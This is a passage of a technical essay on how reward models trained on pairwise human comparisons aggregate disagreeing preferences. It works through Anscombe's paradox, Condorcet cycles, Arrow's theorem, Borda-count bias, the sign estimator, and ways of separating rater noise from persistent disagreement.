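| User 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| User 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | yes, 3 to 2 | yes, 3 to 2 | yes, 3 to 2 | |

The developer turns on all three settings, each with majority support. But users 1, 2 and 3, who are a majority, each disagree with two of the three settings, and would be better served if the developer had made the opposite choice on every one. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. The pattern of votes comes from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025). Nine of the 15 answers in the table agree with the majority, but users 4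 and 5 gave six of those nine. A report that covered each setting separately would show three popular decisions, but not that most users were unhappy with the overall result.

Large majorities prevent this. If the winning side averages at least 75% across the questions, at most a quarter of all answers are on the losing side. If half of the people each disagreed with more than half of the outcomes, their losing answers alone would exceed that quarter, so fewer than half can do so. *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* gives the general rule that if the winning side averages at least 1 − αβ of the voters, no more than a share β of them can disagree with more than a share α of the outcomes. The majorities in the table average 60%, below the 75% needed for the guarantee above. To be sure that at most one user in ten disagrees with more than half of the settings, a developer would need majorities averaging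 at least 95%.

The paradox also cannot occur if every pair of people differs on fewer than 41% of the questions, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023).

When neither condition holds, a developer can depart from some majority decisions. If the assistant in the example asks clarifying questions and adds warnings but doesn't use humour, four of the five users agree with two of the three settings, though user 3 now agrees with none. Baharav and colleagues report that some package always keeps more than half of the majority decisions and has at least as many supporters as opponents, provided everyone gives the questions the same weights. The guarantee fails once people weigh the questions differently. Even two different sets of weights can leave every acceptable package arbitrarily far from the majority decisions.

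### Majorities that go round in a circle

Three users rank responses A, B and C to the career prompt. From best to worst, user 1 ranks them A, B, C; user 2 ranks them B, C, A; and user 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

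Brams and colleagues show that the cycle is a special case of the composite that nobody holds. When the users say whether they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, their answers are 110, 011 and 101, the same three profiles as before. The majority again says yes to all three questions, which gives 111, but this time nobody with a consistent ranking could hold that combination.

A reward model cannot reproduce the cycle because it gives each response a single score. If the first response scores higher than the second, and the second higher than the third, the third cannot score higher than the first. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. In the example, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses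 the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair splits two to one. A developer who took the equal scores to mean that the users had no preference would be wrong about all three of them.

That mistake comes from the scores, not the cycle. A developer who keeps each user's ranking still knows what each user prefers. The cycle does leave the group without a clear winner, because whichever response the developer picks, two of the three users prefer the same alternative. If the assistant can give each user a different response, the developer doesn't need to pick one for the whole group.

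Cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked, a condition introduced by the economist Duncan Black. Suppose A, B and C are a short, a medium and a long version of the same answer. Preferences are single-peaked if each user has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. With an odd number of users, the favourite of the user with the median ideal then beats every other answer. User 3 likes the long answer best and the medium one least, which breaks this pattern and makes the cycle possible. The condition is plausible for length alone, but much less so for answers that differ in length, tone and caution at once. A cycle of three also cannot occur if the majorities average more than two thirds, because a consistent person can say yes to at most two of the three questions in the cycle.

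How often cycles arise in theory depends on the assumed spread of opinion. With three options and a very large electorate, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a 1 in 16 chance of a cycle if every way of dividing voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. Liu, Long and their co-authors assume that people's rankings are random but that better responses tend to rank higher. With three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle then approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. That cycle may involve only poor responses, so another of their results matters more in practice. Under the same assumptions, it also becomes unlikely that any single response beats all the others.

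Real rankings contain more agreement than that. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats each set of rankings of the same options as an election. In 86% of the elections it collected, one option beat every other, and in another 8% some option was never beaten. About 6% had no unbeaten option, although for rankings of cities the figure was 35%. The collection includes results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France, so many of the "voters" are races. For political elections, *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) concludes that there is too little research to say how common cycles are.

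*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) provides the closest measurement for AI feedback, using 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. It found that 4.2% of the pattern in the votes could not be reproduced by any set of scores, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and fitting a single set of scores lost almost no predictive accuracy.

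The 4.2% also doesn't measure how often preferences form cycles. If people prefer A to B and B to C by 60 to 40 each, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they prefer A to C by 69 to 31. An actual split of 55 to 45 would add to the unexplained part, even though the majorities would still rank the models A, B, C, without a cycle. The votes also compare whole models over many prompts. Measuring cycles among individual responses would take several judgments of each pair, and developers often pay for only one.

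A cycle can also arise without disagreement between people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as the voters and reports cycles among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It counts a subject if any three of its six measures produce a cycle, so a high number was likely. Still, one person who judges responses by several criteria, and prefers whichever response wins on most of them, could have cyclic preferences for the same reason.

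### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out what he required of such a rule:

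- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and free of cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on what they think of C. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that a rule can meet all four requirements only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) explains the link with Condorcet. If a rule respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator, some set of individual rankings will make the group's preferences cycle.

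Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a developer should relax independence and let opinions about C affect the order of A and B. Reward modelling already does this, because a response's score depends on which other responses it was compared with. But there are many ways to relax the requirement, and they can produce different winners. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options. C wins under the Borda count, which rewards high average placement. A wins if the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. B wins under a method that breaks a cycle of majority preferences by ignoring the narrowest majority. A developer couldn't determine which winner is correct by collecting more data about those 23 people, since their rankings are already complete.

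The theorem does not make every collective choice arbitrary. Majority rule meets the requirements when there are only two options, and it avoids cycles when preferences are single-peaked. The theorem also assumes that the data contain only rankings. A developer who could measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, on a scale comparable between people, could rank responses by average utility, but such measurements are hard to get. Above all, the theorem does not limit what a developer can learn about an individual's preferences, because it assumes that everyone's ranking is already known.

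### A representative with whom everyone disagrees

Adding up preferences can also produce a model that fits its data perfectly but gets a unanimous preference backwards. Suppose three equally common types of user rank four responses from best to worst: B, C, D, A for the first type, C, D, A, B for the second, and D, A, B, C for the third. The developer collects comparisons of A with B, B with C, and C with D. In each comparison, two thirds of users prefer the first response. The Bradley–Terry model scores each response about 0.69 higher than the next, which reproduces the recorded splits exactly. But it also predicts that people prefer A to D by odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one, when every user prefers D to A.

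A similar contradiction can arise in economics, where many models of the whole economy replace millions of consumers with a single "representative agent" whose purchases equal everyone's purchases added together. Kirman (1992) argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this agent can prefer situation A to situation B even when every real consumer prefers B. He credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, who in 1984 described two consumers with fixed shares of total income.

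The disagreement can arise only when the representative's preference is inferred indirectly. If the community chose bundle Y when it could have afforded bundle X, at least one consumer could have afforded their own part of X but didn't choose it, so not everyone can prefer X. But an economist often infers the representative's preference between two situations from a chain of choices in other situations, much as the reward model linked A to D through B and C, and different people can make up the majority at each link.

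Kirman raises a second objection that applies to AI products. A representative who matches the population today may stop matching it after a change that affects only some people. He cites a study of a proposed rule on borrowing to buy shares, which would have constrained only some investors. The representative fitted before the rule gave misleading predictions of its effects. Similarly, a reward model fitted to all users may predict average reactions well until the company changes something that only novices notice.

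A representative can match the population through every change in people's incomes only under severe conditions. Jerison (1997) notes in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that all consumers would have to divide an extra dollar among goods in the same way. Jackson and Yariv reach similarly strict conditions in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* when they require the representative to share the structure of the population's preferences. Large majorities rule out Anscombe's paradox, but close similarity between consumers doesn't guarantee that such a representative exists. Kirman and a co-author showed that consumers with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can still produce nearly any pattern of total demand.

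Differences between people can make total approval change more smoothly than any one person's approval does. Suppose each user stops reading at a fixed length, but that length varies from user to user. As answers get longer, each person's approval drops all at once, but overall approval falls smoothly. Someone who took the smooth curve to describe a typical user would wrongly expect every extra sentence to bother everyone a little.

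Economists dispute how much the representative agent's failures matter. Kirman thought the concept deserved "a decent burial". Jerison considered that too harsh, because a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have brought the representative in his 1984 example into agreement with the real consumers. He also constructed a case in which compensating people for a doubled price took 56% more income than the representative needed, but it relied on a good that people buy more of as its price rises. If income shares are fixed and people buy more of everything as they grow richer, the price changes economists usually study cannot cause large disagreements between the representative and the consumers. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, gives another safe case, in which a community always divides its income as a planner with a fixed measure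 of social welfare would.

A simpler remedy is for the AI developer to ask users to compare A with D. If the users in the example compared all six pairs equally often, the fitted order would be D, C, B, A, the reverse of the order from three pairs. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked several responses at once, so their data included every pair within a set. The fitted order can still contradict users' preferences between responses that never appeared in the same set, because the reward model can compare those only through other responses.

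## What a single reward model learns when people disagree

In the last example, a reward model contradicted every user because the data covered only three of the six pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters who disagree compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, the average rate at which each response beats the others. This ranking can be the opposite of the ranking by average utility, which is the mean over people of how good a response is for each of them.

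The theorem covers more than disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and his co-authors use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful answer. A reward model that gives each response a single score has to average over all of these somehow.

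### Why the scores follow win rates

Write p(a, c) for the share of comparisons that response a wins against response c, and σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. When the fitting is finished, every response a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the other responses c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number that a actually had, both per round of comparisons. If the prediction were too low, raising a's score would make the data more probable, so the fitting would not be finished.

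Suppose a has a higher score than b. The model predicts that a does better than b against each of the other responses, and that a beats b more than half the time. The predicted total is therefore higher for a, and since predicted totals equal recorded totals, a also won more often in the data. The scores therefore rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. In the four-response example, D wins two thirds of its comparisons on average, C five ninths, B four ninths and A one third, which is why comparing all six pairs gave the order D, C, B, A.

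Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. Every judge values an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the judges value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so every option's average value equals its number. But the share of comparisons an option wins drops from about 89% just below 0.8 to about 45% just above it. The fitted scores closely followed these win rates, not the averages.

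The proof assumes that the reward model can give any score to any response. In a real reward model, the scores of similar responses move together, so the rule holds only approximately.

### A minority with a lot to lose

Siththaranjan and his co-authors give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to help American high-school students apply to college. It asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, federal aid for students from low-income families, but most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else. To put numbers on the example, suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility when an answer covers the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 because they find out how to afford college.

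Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if all customers pick the answer that is better for them, 80% of the comparisons favor the answer without the grant. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores that answer higher by ln 4, about 1.4. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, training with a penalty weight of 0.2 would make it omit the grant 1,024 times as often as it mentioned it.

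This holds even if people sometimes make errors when choosing. If each student chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, the richer students would reject the grant answer 73% of the time and the poorer ones almost never, so it would still lose about 58% of all comparisons.

A single comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Comparing more answers recovers some of that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. Suppose the company compares ten answers. The richer students rank the grant answer one place below the answer without it, while the poorer students rank the grant answer first and the answer without it last, nine places lower. On average, the grant answer ranks 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 place higher, so it gets the higher score, but only because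 the eight other answers happen to fall between the two in the poorer students' rankings.

Majorities outvoting minorities is not the whole problem either. In another of their examples, three groups of users value three responses as follows.

| | 60% of users | 30% of users | 10% of users | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
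| Response C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, which matches the order of the average utilities. The reward model still ranks B first, because B beats C by 90 to 10 while A beats B and C by only 60 to 40 each. Borda count may also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a tenth of all users, all of them A's supporters, falsely picked C over B, B's average win rate would fall below A's and A would rank first.

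None of this proves that a developer should maximise average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility also requires a scale comparable between people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an argument for using the average in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding 100 to all of one person's rewards has no observable effect. If a rule scores each response using only people's rewards for that response, and such additions must not change its ranking, then under mild conditions the rule must be a weighted sum. Equal weights give the average. The argument excludes some well-known alternatives, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off person, but it does not establish that one unit of reward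 means the same for everyone.

### Indifference and polarisation look alike

Suppose that half of the population prefers response A to response B by g units, and that the other half prefers B by the same amount. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula, A's share of the picks is

½ σ(g) + ½ σ(−g) = ½

because σ(−g) = 1 − σ(g). The fitted score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it is zero whatever g is. When g is 0, nobody cares which response they get. When g is 10, everybody cares a great deal, and either response disappoints half of them.

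When people split unevenly between A and B, the reward model gives the two options different rewards, but stronger preferences hardly widen the gap. If 55% prefer A, 45% prefer B, and every preference has the same strength g, the gap cannot exceed log(55/45), or about 0.20. By comparison, when g is 10, average utility is one unit higher under A.

Shirali and his co-authors build an example around the length of summaries. Three equally common types of user have these rewards:

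| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

When users compare a medium summary with a short one, types 1 and 3 each prefer the medium one by 1 unit and pick it 73% of the time. Type 2 prefers the short one by 3 units and picks the medium one only 5% of the time. The three rates average 50.3%. Users also pick the medium summary over the long one 50.3% of the time, because types 1 and 2 swap roles in that comparison. They pick the short and long summaries equally often when comparing those two. The reward model therefore ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward and only type 3 likes it best.

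Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but the effect is small. The medium summary's score leads by 0.013, so with a penalty weight of 0.2 and a starting model that writes all three summaries equally often, the trained model would write the medium one only about 7% more often than either of the others. It would take nearly 100,000 comparisons of the medium and short summaries to distinguish the medium one's 50.3% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence. The bigger problem is that the scores are almost equal, whereas a policy trained on the average rewards would write the short and long summaries each about five times as often as the medium one.

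No type likes medium summaries least, so a developer might choose them as a compromise. But the developer would first need to know that the types disagree, and three nearly equal scores don't show that.

### The other responses in the dataset

Borda count averages over alternatives, so it depends on which ones raters see and how often. Shirali and his co-authors give an example with two equally common types of user.

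| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Response C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

B has the highest average reward and narrowly beats A, winning 50.2% of their direct comparisons. But A beats C 57.5% of the time, while B beats C only 52.0% of the time. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random, with A and B equally likely. The reward model then scores B above A if C makes up 2% of the draws, but A above B if C makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Unlimited data would not help, because more comparisons only make the model more likely to learn the order that C's share determines.

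A developer's own language models usually write the responses that raters compare, so the mix of responses changes whenever the developer changes the models. The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. If A, B and C appear equally often, A scores higher than B. But if every reward gap in the choice formula is halved, which makes everyone's choices less consistent, B scores higher again.

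Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the general case without assuming anything about how people choose. For each prompt and each pair of responses that raters have compared, comparison data encode the probability that one response beats the other. A single set of scores can reproduce those probabilities exactly only if odds multiply along chains of comparisons, so that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. A developer who generates comparisons artificially can guarantee this by drawing the winners and losers independently from separate good and bad sources.

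Mixing people usually breaks the condition, and can do so even when they agree on the ranking. If one person gives three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 1, 2 and 4, the pooled odds that the best beats the worst are 11.0 to one, but multiplying the pooled odds through the middle response gives 11.3. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the fitted model is the closest available approximation to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. Pairs that nobody compared, such as A and D in the previous section, get no weight.

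Shirali and colleagues tested whether these effects arise with real opinions, using US surveys by the Pew Research Center. For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party as three user types, and estimated each type's rewards from how often its members chose each answer. When each answer appeared equally often as the alternative in comparisons, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling from some answers to others changed which answer Borda count ranked first.

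The researchers chose this question because it showed the effect, but it is an odd fit for the theory because people who answer "very likely" are describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone to receive. The wider results are more informative. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (about 20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling was enough. But Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking for most questions. The researchers suggest this is because the political groups often answered alike. Sorting people only by party also misses disagreement within each group, so the surveys do not show how often individual differences would make the two rankings differ.

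### Firm preferences count for less than their strength

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the distortion in terms of people instead of responses. In their model, each response has measurable features, such as detail and warmth, and each person has a list of weights, β, for how much they like each feature. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. If the differences between compared responses follow a bell curve, the standard fit recovers a set of weights proportional to

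E[ w(β) × β ]

where E is the average over people and w(β) is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, with p the chance that the person picks the first response. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0.25 for someone who might as well toss a coin and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same response 99 times in 100. The fit therefore gives more weight to people who choose inconsistently and less to people who choose firmly.

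Suppose that half of users have weights of 2 for detail and −1 for warmth, and the other half have weights of 0 and 1. On average, the population likes detail (a weight of 1) and is neutral about warmth (a weight of 0). Users in the first half have stronger preferences and choose more predictably, so their w is about 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the second half. The opposing weights for warmth therefore don't cancel, and the fitted model gives warmth nearly a quarter as much weight as detail. Plotted as vectors, the fitted weights point about 13 degrees away from the true average.

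In the limit, the fit still responds to the people who care most, although Aouad and his co-authors conclude that it ignores them. A firm person's w shrinks, but it multiplies larger preferences, so the product levels off above zero. In the simplest version of the model, a person with preferences of strength 10 pulls the fit about 1.9 times as hard as someone with the same tastes at strength 1. Average utility would give that person ten times the pull. In the Pell Grant example, likewise, each low-income student counted for one pick per comparison and never more.

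The objection also assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so a person who chooses more predictably must have larger differences in utility. A careful rater with mild preferences would look just like a careless rater with strong ones. If consistency varies mostly because some raters pay more attention, giving consistent raters more influence would favor the attentive rather than those with stronger preferences.

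### When comparisons can reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking does match average utility under one condition. A person's departure from the average is their utility for a response minus the population's average utility for that response. If these departures have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses, then (apart from some unusual distributions) a response with a higher average utility is more likely to beat any given rival and has a higher Borda count.

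This is plausible when the departures are momentary noise, such as a slip of attention or a rushed reading, but much less so when they reflect lasting differences between people. Someone who likes one brisk list more than the average person does will probably like other brisk lists more too, so the departures are not independent. In the Pell Grant example, they also differ in spread, because the grant matters enormously to some students while nobody feels strongly about the alternative.

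Without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations and two responses. Everyone in both populations values response A at 0. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. If people always pick the response they value more, each response wins half the comparisons in both populations. An algorithm that receives the same data from both must rank A and B the same way for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one population.

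A person with a mild preference sometimes picks the other response, so how consistently someone picks a response indicates how strongly they prefer it. Pooling everyone's picks hides this consistency. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. If everyone picks A 60% of the time, people prefer A by 0.4 units on average. But the pooled rate is also 60% if 80% of people pick A three times in four, preferring it by 1.1 units, while the other 20% prefer B by 10 units and almost never pick A. In that case, people prefer B by 1.1 units on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the order of average rewards without information about who gave each judgment, for any model in which the chance of a pick changes smoothly with the reward gap.

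A score gap of 0.4 therefore accurately summarizes the 60–40 split, but it does not measure how much better A is for the population, let alone for any one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each response, which can reveal some of the disagreement.

### Counting picks instead of fitting margins

A developer who cannot collect other data can instead make an assumption about how people's preferences are distributed. Aouad and his co-authors propose the sign estimator, which changes only what the scores are fitted to. The standard method fits scores to match every win rate as closely as possible, while the sign estimator chooses scores that agree with as many of the picks as possible. Whether A beats B in 51% or 99% of comparisons, the aim is to score A higher, by any margin.

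The method relies on symmetry. For any two responses, the number of people who prefer the first by some amount more than average must equal the number who prefer it by the same amount less than average. Write t for the average utility gap and ε for a person's departure from it. The share of people who pick the first response is then

g(t) = E[ σ(t + ε) ]

If t is zero, every person with departure ε has a counterpart with departure −ε. Their chances of picking the first response add up to one, so the share who pick it is one half, and this share rises with t. A majority therefore picks the first response exactly when its average utility is higher, and scores that match every majority choice rank the responses by average utility.

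Economists often assume that tastes follow a bell curve, which is symmetric in this sense. The population in the detail-and-warmth example, where the standard fit was off by 13 degrees, is also symmetric. A majority of that population always picks the more detailed of two responses, however warm either is, and the sign estimator correctly estimates that the population is neutral about warmth.

This accuracy requires a lot of data. Under the paper's assumptions, the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. Finding the scores that agree with the most picks is also computationally hard in general, so in practice the researchers use a smooth approximation and make it steeper as training proceeds.

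The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, given a summary of one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each simulated person and treated the mean of the 200 sets as the truth. They then sampled choices from the simulated people and compared how well each method recovered that mean.

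The standard fit pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, and the sign estimator 41 degrees away. The standard fit disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people twelvefold, these rates rose to 18% and 11%. They also tried sorting users into groups and fitting a separate reward model to each. Using two groups worked better than the standard fit, but using three or five worked worse than using two. The sign estimator beat all of these without using the record of who had made which picks.

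The improvement came even though nothing guaranteed that the simulated people's tastes were symmetric. Still, 41 degrees is a large error. It causes disagreement on only 8% of pairs, probably because much of the error is in features on which the dataset's answers rarely differ. A single language model simulated all the people, and two of them typically differed by only about 10 percentage points in their chance of picking a given answer. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard fit. However, predicting which answer people will pick is a different task from recovering their average utility, which nobody can observe in real data.

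The sign estimator gets the table of users in groups of 60%, 30% and 10% right, because every majority there agrees with average utility. It gets the summaries wrong, because the medium summary wins a bare majority against each of the others. It also gets the Pell Grant wrong, giving the grant answer the lower score because a majority rejects it, even though the average student gains 1.2 units from it. Richer students are 2.2 units below that average and poorer students are 8.8 units above it, so the departures are far from symmetric. Aouad and colleagues criticise the standard fit using a population of the same kind, in which 70% of people mildly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however intense the opposition becomes, so their own sign estimator would choose it too.

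### What other data would add

Numerical ratings would supply the missing information about how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report how much each response is worth to them, ordinary least-squares regression recovers average utility even when the model doesn't know who gave which rating. In the Pell Grant example, the company would average the −1s and the 10s. This works only if people use the scale the same way. A student who rates everything between 4 and 6 would have less influence than one who uses the whole range.

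Another proposal is to record how long each decision takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that response times can make average preferences identifiable from anonymous choices. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold. Strong preferences lead to quick decisions, so people in an evenly divided population with strong opinions would decide faster than people in an indifferent one, even if both populations split 50–50. When people judge long answers, a developer would also have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

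Shirali and colleagues consider a developer who has a judgment from every user type on the same pair of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of independent judgments multiply. When all types agree, the odds that they prefer the first response are therefore e raised to the sum of their reward gaps. That sum has the same sign as the average gap, so a model trained only on unanimous pairs learns to rank responses by their average reward across types.

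One test used a small language model and three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous picks agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and training on unanimous picks raised this to 93.9%. For direct preference optimization, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison favours the unanimous data, because the researchers kept drawing new judgments for each pair until the types agreed, so each label took many more judgments. They also prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly can use the split judgments and still guarantee the right answer. A developer who wants to use all the data would have to fit a separate reward model for each type and average the results.

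On the Pell Grant question, a panel of four richer students and one poorer student would agree only about once in 190 attempts. When it did agree, it would favour the grant answer by about 400 to one. This depends on the formula's assumption that richer students sometimes pick the grant answer by chance. If they always rejected it, the panel would never agree. The company would also have to know which students came from low-income families to put one on every panel.

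## What anonymous comparisons can reveal about disagreement

To put one student from each group on a panel, the company must already know that its customers fall into groups. Anonymous picks often don't show even that. Suppose that 100 raters each compare responses A and B once, and that 50 pick each. At least three different worlds could produce this split:

- Everyone is unsure. Each rater leans towards A at one moment and towards B at the next.
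- The raters are firmly divided. Half would pick A every time, and the other half would pick B every time.
- Nobody has a preference. The raters clicked on something because the form offered no other option.

If everyone is unsure, the disagreement is noise, and the developer can treat the two responses as equally good. If the raters are firmly divided, either response disappoints half of them, which is a reason to personalise. If nobody has a preference, the choices carry no information about the two responses, and the developer should ask a different question or collect richer answers.

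### What a forced choice leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much an anonymous forced choice can reveal. They score a judgment as +1 if the rater prefers A, −1 if the rater prefers B and 0 if the rater has no preference. Write m for the average score that one person would give if they could judge the same pair many times. Someone who always prefers A has an m of 1, and someone who prefers A three times in four has an m of 0.5. Three quantities then describe the population:

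- μ, the aggregate direction, is the average of m over people.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between people.
- α is the share of judgments in which the rater has no preference.

Response A's share of the picks is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous data determine μ. They confine the other two quantities only to a range:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits follow from arithmetic. Someone who has no preference 30% of the time must have an m between −0.7 and 0.7, and averaging over people gives the limit on α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. The variance is that average minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ². Saravanan and his co-authors also prove that every combination inside the range is possible.

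The vote split determines τ and α only when it is unanimous. For the 50–50 split, μ is 0, so τ and α can each be anything from 0 to 1 as long as their sum is at most 1. For the career prompt, where 75 of 100 contractors picked A, μ is 0.5. All 100 contractors might prefer A three times in four, which would make τ and α both zero. Or 75 might always prefer A and 25 always prefer B, which would make τ 0.75. Or 50 might always prefer A while the other 50 have no preference and split evenly, which would make α 0.5 and τ 0.25.

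Saravanan and colleagues prove that any rule for telling two such worlds apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many picks the developer collects, because both worlds produce identical data.

These results assume that each rater has a stable type, that the raters are a random sample of the population, and that raters without a preference pick as if they had tossed a fair coin. The last assumption is generous. If people without a preference tend to click on the longer response, for example, even the aggregate direction is uncertain. Suppose that 75 of the 100 contractors had no preference and clicked on A because it was longer, while the other 25 preferred B. A would win by 75 to 25, although everyone with a preference preferred B. Showing the responses in random order would balance out a habit of clicking on the left-hand one, but not a habit of clicking on the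 longer one.

### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can separate firm division from momentary noise by giving some raters the same comparison again. If a rater picks A with probability p, the chance of two different answers is 2p(1 − p). If P is the average of p over all raters, two raters drawn at random disagree with probability 2P(1 − P). The gap between the second figure and the average of the first is twice the variance of p. Since m equals 2p − 1, its variance is four times as large, which gives

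disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = τ/2

Suppose that two raters disagree on a comparison 40% of the time, and that the same rater, asked twice, gives different answers 15% of the time. The gap is 25 percentage points, so τ is 0.5. Of the 40 points of disagreement, 15 come from momentary noise and forced picks, and 25 come from lasting differences between people.

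The same figures show how much a developer could gain by learning about individuals. Raters who disagree with each other 40% of the time must split about 72 to 28. A developer who always predicted the majority's answer would be right 72% of the time, while one who predicted each rater would repeat their earlier answer would be right 85%. If τ were zero, knowing someone's earlier answer would not improve the prediction.

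The calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, apart from the stable preference behind both. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent will seem to have a firmer preference than they do, which inflates τ. A rater who has no preference but always clicks on the left-hand response also inflates τ, unless the developer swaps the order the second time. If people change their minds between the two answers, τ comes out too low.

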